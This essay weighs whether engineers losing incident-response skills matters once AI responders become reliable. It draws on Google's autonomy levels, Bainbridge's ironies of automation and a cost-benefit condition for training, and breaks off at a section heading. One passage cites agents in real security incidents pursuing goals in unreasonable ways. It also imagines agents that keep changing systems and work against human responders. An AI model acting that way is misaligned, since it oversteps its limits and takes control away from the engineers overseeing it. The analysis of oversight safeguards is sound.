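# Does It Matter If Engineers Lose Incident-Response Skills to Reliable AI?

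## Incident response and what is being handed to AI

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running software service that someone must deal with, such as a shop's payment page returning errors or a search engine becoming very slow. Incident response is the work of getting the service running properly again. Companies that depend on such services keep an on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to answer alerts at any hour. At large companies this is often a specialist in site reliability engineering (SRE), a profession that started at Google more than twenty years ago and that keeps large software services running, partly by automating their operation. In the past two years AI agents have begun to do some of this work. Vendors call such an agent an "AI SRE". The plainer term "AI responder" covers any AI agent that investigates incidents and may also repair them.

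Human engineers on call have to respond quickly. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the profession, gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users touch directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. These times are short because a service that must be up 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. The full work on an incident takes far longer. Google put the average at six hours, including the diagnosis, the repair, the bug fixes and the written review.

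### One incident, handled twice

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) simulates an outage in the infrastructure that many Google products run on. The pager goes off at 11 a.m., and nobody knows yet that the cause is a logic error in a recent configuration change.

An engineer working by hand would acknowledge the alert and judge how bad the problem is. The next step is to stop the harm before looking for the cause, which surprises newcomers. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the cause first. Engineers use the term mitigation for an action that stops the harm to users, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The few standard mitigations are restarting the program, undoing the latest release, sending the traffic elsewhere and adding machines.

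Suppose the engineer restarts the program and nothing improves. The engineer now needs to find the cause, and so checks dashboards and logs, forms a guess and looks for evidence against it. It helps to ask what changed last, since a working system usually keeps working until something disturbs it, and to compare the failing program with others on the same machines. Here the other programs are healthy, so the machines are probably not the cause, and the release history points to the configuration change. The engineer undoes it and the errors stop. Afterwards comes a postmortem, a written review that explains what happened without blaming anyone and lists changes meant to prevent it from happening again. Teams track both time to mitigate, which is how long it takes to stop the harm, and time to resolve, which is how long it takes to fully fix the fault.

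In Carlesso and Medrano Llamas's account, the engineer types requests to Google's Gemini model at a terminal. The model fetches the details of the alert, scans the logs for anomalies, looks for measurements that moved together and proposes a restart. The engineer approves, but the restart fails. Within seconds the model reports that this job is the only one failing in its group of machines. The engineer points it to a folder of source code. In under two minutes it finds the faulty configuration change, and on request it writes a patch that reverts the change and adds a safeguard. After one more command, it collects the timeline, drafts the postmortem and files the follow-up tasks.

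This is a demonstration by the company that makes the model, and real incidents are messier. Still, the engineer in it made four or five decisions and gathered almost none of the evidence.

### What routine incidents teach

Palcuie's job is to keep Claude, Anthropic's AI model, running. In a March 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie asked a room of engineers what an engineer has learned if the AI finds the fault and suggests the rollback, and the engineer approves it and it works. Palcuie admitted to having no settled answer.

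Ordinary incidents teach engineers, among other things, how a system behaves when nothing is wrong. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, Yildiz, whose company iLert sells an AI responder, described a service that hits its limits every midnight, and sometimes crashes, because scheduled jobs run then. An engineer who hasn't seen this before may spend an hour on it, when a colleague who recognized the pattern would go back to bed.

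Engineers also learn which signals mislead. Claude's servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, to avoid processing it again. When that store fails, the servers must suddenly redo much of that work. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double just as the errors appear, which looks like a surge in demand. Each time Claude was given the graph, it concluded that the service needed more machines, and Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixed this case but not others in which two lines rise together. Palcuie said that new colleagues misread the same graph, and that the people who don't are those who have been through the outage before.

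Incident response also requires knowing which services depend on which. In *Shift-AI*, Aires describes an agent at Mercedes-Benz.io, a software company belonging to the carmaker, that investigated one service when the fault was in another that the first had only recently begun to depend on. Nobody had given the agent a map showing the new dependency. It produced a plausible report that focused on the wrong service. Aires acknowledges that the human arrangement had been fragile too, because everyone else relied on a few people who remembered the architecture and knew which services were noisy and which releases to distrust.

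It is not clear how much of this knowledge depends on routine incidents. Kalache (2026) argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that they are the safe way to build an intuition for how systems fail, since little is at stake in any one of them. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* partly supports this. It says that an engineer in an outage can try only a few of hundreds of possible actions, and that learning to discard the bad ones comes in part from time and exposure. But the same chapter harshly criticizes training people by feeding them alerts and tickets. It recommends old postmortems, contained breakages for trainees to repair, and exercises in which they work out an unfamiliar service without help from its owners. Routine incidents are therefore one way to learn among several, though they have the advantage that nobody has to schedule them.

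### Google's levels of autonomy

How much practice engineers lose depends on which steps the AI takes over. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sorts the possibilities into five levels, L0 to L4.

| Level | Watching for trouble | Investigating | Approving an action | Carrying it out | Directing a response of many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automatic | Human | Human | Human | Human |
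| L1, assisted | Automatic | Automatic | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial | Automatic | Automatic | Human | Automatic | Human |
| L3, high | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Human |
| L4, full | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

Investigation, the step that teaches engineers the most, is the first to be handed to AI, at L1. Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as critical for safety, because from L3 on the agent changes live systems without asking. At L3 it handles only well-defined kinds of incident. At L4 it also handles unfamiliar ones, trying a second remedy when the first does nothing and undoing an action that made matters worse. An agent moves up a level when its answers match ones verified by human experts often enough to be statistically convincing, so the process depends on experts who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

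Google's AI responder, AI Operator, works at two of these levels. When an alert arrives, it starts several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents, and it can launch more agents to examine one part in depth. It uses the results to settle on a cause and choose a mitigation. A human engineer must accept the mitigation for critical operations (L2), but AI Operator proceeds without approval for minor incidents (L3). It then waits for a set period and starts a new investigation if the alert hasn't cleared.

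AI Operator sends each proposed action to a separate system rather than acting on the machines directly. That system offers a fixed set of permitted tools, does a dry run of the action, confirms that it concerns an open incident and checks for other actions already under way. It also considers context, since taking a group of machines out of service may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous when regional demand peaks. If the risk looks high, the system stops the agent from acting alone and sends the request to a human for approval. Engineers also have a "red button" that halts all agents' actions at once.

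When AI Operator cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it calls a human and posts the whole history of its investigation so the engineer doesn't have to start from nothing. That engineer therefore gets the cases the agent could not solve, along with a record of reasoning that may already be wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but that figure counts all runs, not just successful ones, and one of the two example runs they show produced a wrong diagnosis.

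### How far the handover has gone

The largest numbers come from companies that sell these systems. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), an August announcement, reports that the company's agent serves more than 3,000 internal services and has processed over 1.5 million incidents, "up to 50%" of them without human intervention. "Up to" could refer to the best service or the best month. In April, Microsoft had counted more than 35,000 incidents that the agent handled autonomously over nine months. Half of 1.5 million is 750,000, so either use grew sharply over the summer or the two counts measure different things, and probably both. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that their company, Cognition, has an agent that handles thousands of alerts a day and, at one customer, AngelList, dealt with half of all incidents from start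 to finish.

On-call engineers give a more mixed picture. In March 2026, Palcuie said that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents, and pointed to the team's open job postings as proof. By then, however, Palcuie had started consulting Claude before looking at any dashboard. One reason was an incident on New Year's Eve, when errors rose on one of Anthropic's models. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, found roughly 200 accounts sending them, then found some 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and concluded that the problem was fraud. Palcuie would otherwise have filed a bug and stopped investigating. At Mercedes-Benz.io, Aires reported in mid-2026 that AI agents checked logs and recent releases first, while people still decided on every action.

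The field has changed a lot since March, though. In November 2026 Nawaz Dhandala, the founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, said on DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that he would hand the pager to an AI agent now but would not have six months earlier. Dhandala has a product to sell, and the host, Darin Pope, did not think he could hand over the pager himself. *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026) collects answers from an online question session at Incident Fest 2026, where Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs favoured letting AI read systems during an incident but not change them. The market is moving toward giving AI more control. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2 December 2026) covers a new NeuBird product that makes an AI agent the incident commander, the role that coordinates everyone else. The agent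 brings in people when it needs their judgment.

By late 2026, it seems that AI responders commonly do the first investigation at companies that have adopted them, and that at some they also close a large share of routine incidents, while people still decide most of the risky actions. Even this limited use takes away a good deal of engineers' practice. iLert aims to finish its diagnosis within four minutes, about the time an engineer woken at night needs to acknowledge the alert and reach a laptop.

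### The question and the skills it concerns

The important long-run question is whether it would still matter that people had lost incident-response skills if the AI layer were reliable. Whether today's AI responders are good enough is a question about current products, and the answer changes every few months.

"Reliable" here covers both capability, which is how good the AI's work is when it functions, and reliability in the strict sense, which is how often it functions. A responder could diagnose faults better than any engineer and still be unreachable when the network fails. Palcuie's duties include repairing Claude without Claude's help. "Reliable" also doesn't mean perfect, since a perfect responder would leave nothing to argue about. If a team has a hundred incidents a year and its AI responder settles 99 of them, the engineer on call for the remaining one may not have handled an incident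 in years.

That person may have lost a skill through lack of use (deskilling), or may have joined after the agents arrived and never acquired it (never-skilling). Either way, the team is short of fallback skill, the ability to do the task unaided when the automation fails or is unavailable. There is some tension in Google's position. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially. But in *AI in SRE*, a shorter article, two of the same engineers, Malesevic and Heiser, require every agent to have a backup, "automated or manual", and a manual backup needs somebody who can carry it out. They also want continuity plans to cover the failure of the AI.

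Much of the disagreement comes from treating "skill" as one thing. Operating a system means running it day to day, which includes reading its dashboards, releasing new versions, and applying known fixes. Repairing it means working out why it fails when the known fixes don't work. Designing it means building it so that a whole class of failure cannot occur. In the simulated outage at Google, the restart was operation, tracing the fault to a configuration change was repair, and the safeguard in the patch was design.

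These skills may fade at different rates. An engineer might forget the command for a restart within months but could look it up in a manual. Knowing how to repair a system is harder to write down. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes a real case in which an application slowed nearly tenfold over a weekend. None of the usual explanations fit, because there was no sustained rise in traffic, the last change was days old, and other applications on the same infrastructure were fine. No standard remedy fits such a case, so someone has to reason from how the system works.

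Google wants its engineers to move into design, setting the limits within which agents act. Palcuie hopes for something similar, with AI handling the obvious rollbacks while people build things that prevent incidents. This depends on people being able to learn to design systems without having spent years repairing them. Dhandala's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so for a team like that, an incident may be one of the few remaining times anyone looks closely at how the system works.

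## The argument that lost skill stops mattering once the AI is reliable

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilization advances by adding to the "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". One of his examples was Arabic numerals. Before they reached Europe, multiplication was difficult, and dividing whole numbers took great mathematical ability. By 1911 schoolchildren did both by following a few steps. Whitehead also noticed that mathematicians had lost skill at arithmetic. They did very little of it because they worked with letters instead of particular numbers, and many were not especially good at it. He didn't present this as a problem, since good notation frees the mind for harder mathematics.

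The same reasoning applies to incident response. Once AI does the work reliably, engineers will let their own skill decline to the level that is still worth the time it takes to maintain. This decline is no loss, because they spend the time saved on something more valuable. This is the equilibrium argument, named after the economists' term for a state that nobody has a reason to change.

The economist Friedrich Hayek quoted Whitehead's line in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) and applied it to whole economies. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it. Hardly any of them know whether a source of tin has dried up or somebody has found a new use for the metal, and they don't need to. Hayek argued that people constantly benefit from knowledge they don't have themselves. Somebody in the tin market does know what happened, though, whereas if an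 AI responder handles every failure of a service, there may be no person who knows how that service fails. Hayek was also describing habits and institutions that had already proved successful, so his argument supports letting engineers lose the skill only after the AI has proved reliable.

### Attention, practice and pay

Incident response takes up a lot of engineers' time. Google puts the work for each incident at six hours, so an engineer can handle at most two in a twelve-hour shift. Google also caps on-call duty at a quarter of an engineer's time. With two people on call at any moment, a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers, so round-the-clock cover takes up the equivalent of two full-time engineers even when there are no incidents.

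*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that teams set their alarms to go off only when something is clearly wrong, because an alarm may wake an engineer. They ignore smaller signs, such as a queue that is slightly longer than usual for the day of the week, or slow requests that have become 3% slower. An agent could look into all of these, so a team with a reliable one would get its engineers' time back and also catch small problems before they became outages. Tane is building a product of this kind, called polylane.

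There is some evidence that people put freed attention to use. In a survey of 132 employees that Anthropic published in December 2025, staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, including tests, documentation and small repairs to long-standing annoyances. These are guesses by employees of the company that makes the model, and Anthropic couldn't tell where the rest of the saved time went. Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE* gives an example closer to incident response. Engineers often leave badly structured code alone because rewriting it is such a big job, even when a rewrite would make the service much more reliable. Zelesko, who leads Google's SRE teams, expects agents to make these rewrites practical. If he is right, time saved on incidents goes into preventing more of them, which saves more time.

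Keeping up the skill also costs money. Google's handbook recommends that every engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who lose touch with a system become overconfident or underconfident and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. Google also runs "Wheel of Misfortune" exercises, in which a team rehearses an outage, and a yearly company-wide disaster drill that lasts several days. Routine incidents used to provide much of the practice for free, but when an AI responder handles them, practice becomes a separate expense that a manager has to justify.

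Some people have already decided that certain skills aren't worth keeping. Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, and one admitted to losing skills but said that they could come back if necessary, adding "I just don't need them anymore!" Another objected to the word "rusty" because it implies that coding will one day go back to the way it was. A third occasionally solves a problem without Claude to stay sharp, even when Claude could do it. Each of them is weighing the effort of keeping a skill against how likely they are to need it, and this fits the equilibrium argument. But the first engineer's reasoning applies better to programming than to incidents, because a programmer can relearn a forgotten skill over a few weeks, while an on-call engineer may have only five minutes.

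Anyone making this argument also has to explain where the remaining experts will come from. The usual answer is that they will be scarce, so companies will pay them well, and the pay will attract enough people. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, followed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and show that workers became scarcer and better paid in some, while the opposite happened in others. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% and their number fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training, and left the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their number rose by 175%. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who are now far more numerous and earn less because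 satellite navigation made their knowledge of local streets lose its value.

In the model from Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), the outcome for workers depends on whether automation removes the easier or the harder tasks in their job. If the AI closes routine incidents and passes on the difficult ones, on-call engineers end up like the paper's accounting clerks, who lost their easier tasks. If it investigates everything and asks a human to approve the result, they may end up more like the inventory clerks, who lost their harder tasks, because diagnosis was the expert part of the job. Google's autonomy levels start with the second, less favourable arrangement.

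Pay for this work might therefore fall first and rise later. Autor and Thompson describe a similar reversal in Amazon's warehouses, where software made the jobs simpler and robots may now make them more technical, better paid and scarcer. A temporary fall in pay would harm incident response, because the experts of the 2030s would have to start training while pay was low.

### When practice pays

A simple condition captures most of the argument. Suppose a company has N incidents a year and its AI responder fails to settle a share p of them, which then go to people. Let D be the extra loss per failure when those people are out of practice, and let C be the yearly cost of keeping them in practice. Practice is worth paying for when

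N × p × D > C.

D is the part of an outage's cost that practice can save. If an outage costs $250,000 with unpractised responders and $200,000 with practised ones, D is $50,000.

All the figures in the following table are invented. C is $300,000 in every row, which would pay for about six weeks of practice for each member of an eight-person team if an engineer costs $300,000 a year.

| Incidents a year (N) | Share the AI fails on (p) | Failures a year | Extra loss per failure (D) | Yearly benefit of practice | Does practice pay? |
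|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

With a thousand incidents a year and an extra loss of $50,000 per failure, practice breaks even if the AI fails on six incidents, or 0.6%. The AI in the second row fails on only 0.1%, so the company would spend $300,000 on practice to save $50,000. Canceling the practice is sensible, even though one incident that year will go worse than it had to. This is the strongest case for the equilibrium argument, and it doesn't require a perfect AI.

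The third row has the same AI but more expensive failures, so practice again saves more than it costs. A company therefore needs to know both the failure share and what the remaining failures cost, and D may not stay the same while p falls. If an AI responder learns to handle the cheap and common failures first, the ones it still gets wrong will be unusually expensive. A team could then move from the first row to the third while believing it had moved to the second.

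The number of incidents may also change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues discuss a future in which AI multiplies the volume of code by four to ten, but nobody knows whether incidents would grow in proportion. If they did, fourfold growth would raise the benefit in the second row to $200,000, which is still too little to justify practice. Tenfold growth would raise it to $500,000, as in the last row, and cancel out a tenfold improvement in the AI.

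The condition can also explain why a few experts would remain. If ten companies were like the one in the second row, none should pay $300,000 for practice on its own. Together, though, they would have ten failures a year and practice would save them $500,000, so sharing one practised team would be worth the cost. Google has already done something similar internally. Zelesko describes a five-year effort to put the whole company on common systems for releases, monitoring, capacity and incident response. An engineer who supports YouTube can now also support Workspace, Google's office software, because the tools are the same, so Zelesko wants more generalists and fewer engineers with deep knowledge of one service.

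Sharing experts between companies would be harder, because much of what an on-call engineer knows is specific to one company's systems. The graph that misled both Claude and Anthropic's new staff would probably mislead a visiting expert too. The shared team would understand common kinds of failure but would have to learn during the outage how that company's systems fail.

The condition is much cruder than economists' formal models of decisions about skill. Its most serious fault is probably that it treats the AI's failure share, p, as independent of human skill. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it with the same skills that fade when Claude does the work. One employee worried less about working without AI than about being able to use it safely. In an incident, a practised engineer might reject a wrong diagnosis that an unpractised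 one would approve. If so, p rises when practice stops, and a manager who treats it as fixed will underestimate the value of practice.

### How much people would still have to understand

People who make this argument differ a lot in how much skill they expect engineers to lose. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google would give up the least. They would let manual intervention skills go, but they want engineers to set the agents' limits and check the data Google uses to test the agents.

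When an engineer at Google marks an incident as mitigated, the software suggests a precise description of the action that worked, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Google calls the human-verified answers "Gold" data. Every night it runs its agents on recent real incidents and grades them against these answers. An agent gets credit only if it names the exact action, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone doesn't count. A tired engineer who isn't sure what fixed the problem will be tempted to accept the suggestion, and if it's wrong, the mistake becomes part of the standard for judging the agents. Google's plan therefore removes a lot of manual operation but still needs people who can diagnose a fault.

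In the interview with Zelesko, the host asked what happens when the machine hands control back to a person who has no experience. Zelesko replied that engineers should still know the production systems, though this knowledge may be "abstracted up a few levels", and that AI can teach them the architecture whenever they need it. This may work well for an engineer preparing for a shift, but it is less reassuring during an outage, when the engineer would be learning while users wait and the AI might itself be down. Zelesko expects engineers to be on call much less, but for now wants a human involved in any mitigation that changes a live system.

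There are good precedents for Google's optimism. In Google's *The One With Stephanie Hippo and Observability*, Hippo, who has managed SRE teams at the company, recalls a professor who used to spend 30 days installing an operating system and liked it that way. Hardly anyone now regrets losing that skill. An older chapter of Google's handbook, *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, gives a larger example, Borg, which distributes programs across the company's machines. Engineers once logged in to machines to maintain them, but Borg's automation now finds the broken ones, moves their work elsewhere and sends them for repair. It handles thousands of machines a day without any effort from SRE. This is an easier case than incident response, though, because a broken machine is a standard event with a standard remedy, and with thousands of cases a day Google can see how often the automation gets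 it wrong.

In its chapter on automation, now about ten years old, Google conceded that people who rarely touch a system lose their fluency and their understanding of it goes out of date, so they cannot run it when the automation fails. It thought this problem was worst where automation had replaced manual actions that everyone assumed people could still perform. In time, the tools for doing the work by hand disappear, and the assumption becomes false. Google concluded that systems should become more autonomous, but in the same handbook it also told teams to put every engineer on call regularly and to run drills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues have kept the recommendation for more autonomy but mostly dropped the advice on regular on-call work and drills.

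Tane would remove people from more of the work. An agent would examine every alert and close the false alarms, attaching its reasoning. It would investigate the real ones by testing several explanations at once, then write a fix and give it to an engineer with the evidence. The engineer would only have to say yes or no, a task Tane describes as "Judgement, not archaeology". The agent would page a human to investigate only when it met something "genuinely novel".

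Saying yes or no to a fix can take a good deal of knowledge. On DevOps Paradox, Darin Pope gave the example of a program that crashes because a value it expects is missing. An agent may add a line that checks for the missing value without finding out why it was missing. The crashes stop and the fix looks reasonable, but the fault remains elsewhere in the system. To reject this fix, the reviewer has to suspect a problem that doesn't appear in the evidence. Engineers have usually learned to suspect such problems through the digging that Tane wants to abolish. Novel cases are harder still, and under this scheme they are the only ones a human would investigate.

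Tane suggests that doubtful teams give an agent their noisiest alert, the one that everybody dismisses without reading, and count over two weeks how often an engineer concludes anything that the agent missed. This is an easy way to start measuring p. But mistakes on an alert that everyone ignores do almost no harm, so a good result is weak evidence about the failures in the third row of the table.

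Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, makes the most radical version of this argument in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). He thinks AI-written code looks familiar today only because the models learned from human-written code. Chess and Go programs also imitated humans at first, but after training against themselves they played moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects programs to become "algorithmic objects", which people can test from the outside but mostly cannot understand. People could look inside one, but doing so would be very expensive and might not reveal much. AI tools would establish that the code is correct and safe, and the AI that wrote it could later repair it.

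Shavit is predicting something that has not happened yet, and is cheerful about how much trust it involves. Shavit compares it to farmers who weigh a pig by balancing it against rocks and then estimate what a rock weighs. Shavit argues that programming already works a bit like this, since managers use a colleague's code based on their estimate of that colleague's ability. That is true, but the manager can usually ask a second colleague to read the code.

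If nobody can understand the code, as in Shavit's world, practice at tracing faults through it makes little difference, so D is close to zero even when an outage costs millions. By the condition for keeping skill, a company would be right not to pay for that practice, even though its failures would be as harmful as ever. People would still need to know what a program is supposed to do. They could also use the standard mitigations, which don't require reading code, so practice at those might still be worth paying for.

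When those measures fail, Shavit's plan depends entirely on the AI being available. That is a reasonable assumption when a shop's payment page breaks, provided the shop and the AI don't rely on the same failed network or data centre. But it is a poor assumption when the AI service itself breaks, and Palcuie already has to repair that service without Claude's help.

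## The argument that rare failures make human skill matter more

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more important the human operator's contribution may be, because the operator has to do whatever the system cannot. She was writing about industrial plants that computers had begun to control, with some examples from aircraft, but an engineer who has to repair an AI service without that AI's help is in the same position. Applied to incident response, her reasoning becomes the fallback argument that automation leaves people the hardest failures while removing the practice they need to handle them.

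### The operator in an automated plant

Bainbridge describes designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient and try to replace them. They automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which may be an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought about how to support. Designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in the plant.

The operator now has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, using skills that have faded. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. A veteran who has only been watching may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Yet operators take over mainly when something is already wrong, which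 calls for more skill than usual.

Knowledge of how the plant works fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that the reader once passed an exam in and has not used since. She thought that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand and were "riding on their skills", but later supervisors would never have had those skills.

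Monitoring is also hard. Even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller. Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, considered the problems Bainbridge described still unsolved.

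Monitoring is also difficult because the computer makes decisions faster than the operator and takes more into account, which is why the company installed it. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Her conclusion concerns what keeps an operator competent, so it is compatible with the condition for when practice is worth its cost to a company, under which rarer failures make practice less worth paying for. If both are true, rarer failures make training more necessary for competence but harder to justify.

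### From the control room to the on-call engineer

Some of this doesn't apply to software. On-call engineers don't stare at a quiet screen for hours, because an alert wakes them, as Bainbridge recommended. She also thought that where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to stop it automatically, and undoing a software release is often both. But approving an AI responder's diagnosis is quite close to the task she called impossible. The engineer has to decide whether the agent's answer looks right, when the agent has searched far more data than the engineer could read in the time.

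Allspaw (2013), in *A Mature Role for Automation*, applied these ideas to running websites. He described the "left-over principle", under which engineers automate everything they can and leave people the tasks that are too trivial or infrequent to be worth automating, or too complex or irregular to automate. He quotes David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, two researchers on human-machine systems, who would accept the principle only where the automation is guaranteed always to work and never to need a person suddenly. They doubted that such cases exist. An AI responder that resolves 99 incidents out of 100 doesn't meet their condition.

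Allspaw also objected that the automated tasks and the remaining ones are almost never independent. In October 2026 he returned to the subject, criticizing the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's share of the work without changing the rest. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (November 2026), Allspaw imagines how this could go wrong. An agent summarizes the alerts in an incident but leaves out an odd detail that a veteran would have spotted. Veterans have learned to cross-check its answers, though their managers don't count this as work. Newer engineers have had the agent since their first day and treat its answer as the diagnosis. Eventually it suggests a common fault that hides an uncommon one, somebody applies the wrong remedy, and the official account is that the engineer should have verified the suggestion first.

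This case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen. But it shows that a simple comparison of human and machine hours leaves out the time somebody spends checking the machine's work.

Kalache, who works at Rootly, a vendor in this market, predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall, but that complex incidents will take much longer because responders will be less familiar with their systems. This prediction could in principle be tested. Rootly has helped to build incident simulations for engineers, so it has an interest in the problem being real.

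The usual incident averages will not settle whether the loss of human skill matters. *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) gives the example of a month with nine incidents of ten minutes and one of six hours. The average is 45 minutes, which is not close to the length of any of them. Suppose an AI responder cuts the nine short incidents to two minutes each, but the long one grows to seven hours because the engineers are out of practice. The average still falls to about 44 minutes, so the company thinks its incident response has improved.

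A longer average resolution time can just as easily be mistaken for a loss of skill. If the AI closes the nine short incidents alone, the average for incidents that people handle rises from 45 minutes to six hours, even though no engineer has become worse. A fair test would compare similar difficult incidents before and after the company adopted AI, but one company has few of those. AI may also speed up the difficult ones, as Claude did when it traced a rise in errors to fraud that Palcuie would have missed. Kalache's prediction comes true only if the loss of practice outweighs this help.

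Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies to Tane, whose agents would page an engineer when they hit a problem they couldn't solve. Hochstein expects that one day the agents will instead try a remedy, make the incident worse and keep trying. He expects people to join late, perhaps only because somebody notices that something is very wrong. They will have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to work against agents that are still making changes.

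Google's red button, which halts all of its agents, would end the conflict between them, but engineers would still have to work out what state the agents had left the system in. Beth Adele Long's rule that AI should only read systems during an incident, not change them, would prevent the conflict altogether. In the session that Salter recorded, she explains that permission to change systems is likely to be dangerous if it is powerful enough to be useful. Under her rule, however, someone still has to get up at night to approve a routine restart.

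These versions of the fallback argument all depend on two assumptions: that some failures will still reach people, and that a practised person could do something about them. The objection to losing routine incidents also depends on the assumption that engineers build the skill by handling those incidents.

### Will failures keep reaching people?

One reply is that the failures are temporary, because a later model may handle whatever this one cannot. Past predictions about what machines can't do give this some support. Allspaw's 2013 article reproduces a list of things that people did better than machines, taken from a 1951 report by Paul Fitts and others. The list includes improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and AI responders now do all three to some extent when they form and test explanations for an outage. Bainbridge held back from a joke about the limits of computers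 because "technology has a way of catching up with such remarks". An argument that depends on a fixed list of things AI can't do will probably go out of date.

Better models don't remove every source of failure, though. Even a very capable AI responder can't help when nobody can reach it. The growing volume of AI-written code may also cause more incidents. According to a discussion reported in InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, how many more depends on how likely each change is to cause a failure, which in turn depends on the quality of the code and the tests.

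Hochstein also expects better models to be harder to reason about. He cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which implies that a controller must become more complex to handle a wider range of situations. As evidence that agents can surprise people, he cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents pursued their goals in ways that a human colleague would have considered unreasonable. These incidents are good evidence that agents can fail strangely, but weak evidence of how often they will fail. A later model might fail less often but in ways that are harder to understand.

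The later model also can't help the engineer who has an outage tonight. Presumably, some failures will reach people for as long as companies use imperfect AI responders, though the number could be very small.

### What a practised engineer could add

In *Heroic saves are near misses*, Chapman (2026) imagines a login system that starts rejecting valid passwords at three in the morning. An engineer who knows the system deeply fixes it in forty minutes, when anyone else would have needed hours just to diagnose it. People who make the fallback argument expect this kind of saving from skilled engineers.

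With a good AI responder, however, the engineer takes over only after the AI has failed. A practised engineer may also be unable to fix a fault that a very capable agent cannot fix, and in that case the practice would not have helped. Some failures also happen too fast for any person to respond. Bainbridge wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

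The case for practice is much stronger when the AI is unavailable. If an AI responder is down for three hours, the incidents in that time will be much the same mix as on any other day, and most will be ordinary ones such as a bad release. An engineer in practice can handle these, but one who hasn't rolled back a release for two years may struggle. Writers who follow Bainbridge tend to concentrate on the most difficult incidents and so neglect what may be the clearest use of fallback skill, which is handling ordinary incidents while the AI is down.

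People can also help when the AI is working but wrong. Reed, who manages incidents at the company Chime, describes an example in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk published in May 2026. During an incident, engineers needed to copy a feature from a service written in Java to one written in Go, a programming language they hardly knew, so they used AI. The AI's code had no tests, was difficult for them to review, and caused a second incident. Reed thinks this made the outage two or three times longer, but admits that he can't prove it. He is sure that if the team had mentioned it was using AI, the person coordinating the response would have brought in more help, and he thinks they would probably have found someone who knew Go.

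A team of specialists shared between companies could provide some of this help, and the worst failures of fifty companies would give it plenty to practise on. But the specialists wouldn't know each company's systems, and they might not be free when needed. Chapman calls the forty-minute rescue a near miss because it depended on one person being there. A shared team has a similar weakness on a larger scale, because if fifty companies rely on the same AI model and it goes down, they will all call the same specialists within the hour.

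### Whether routine incidents build the skill

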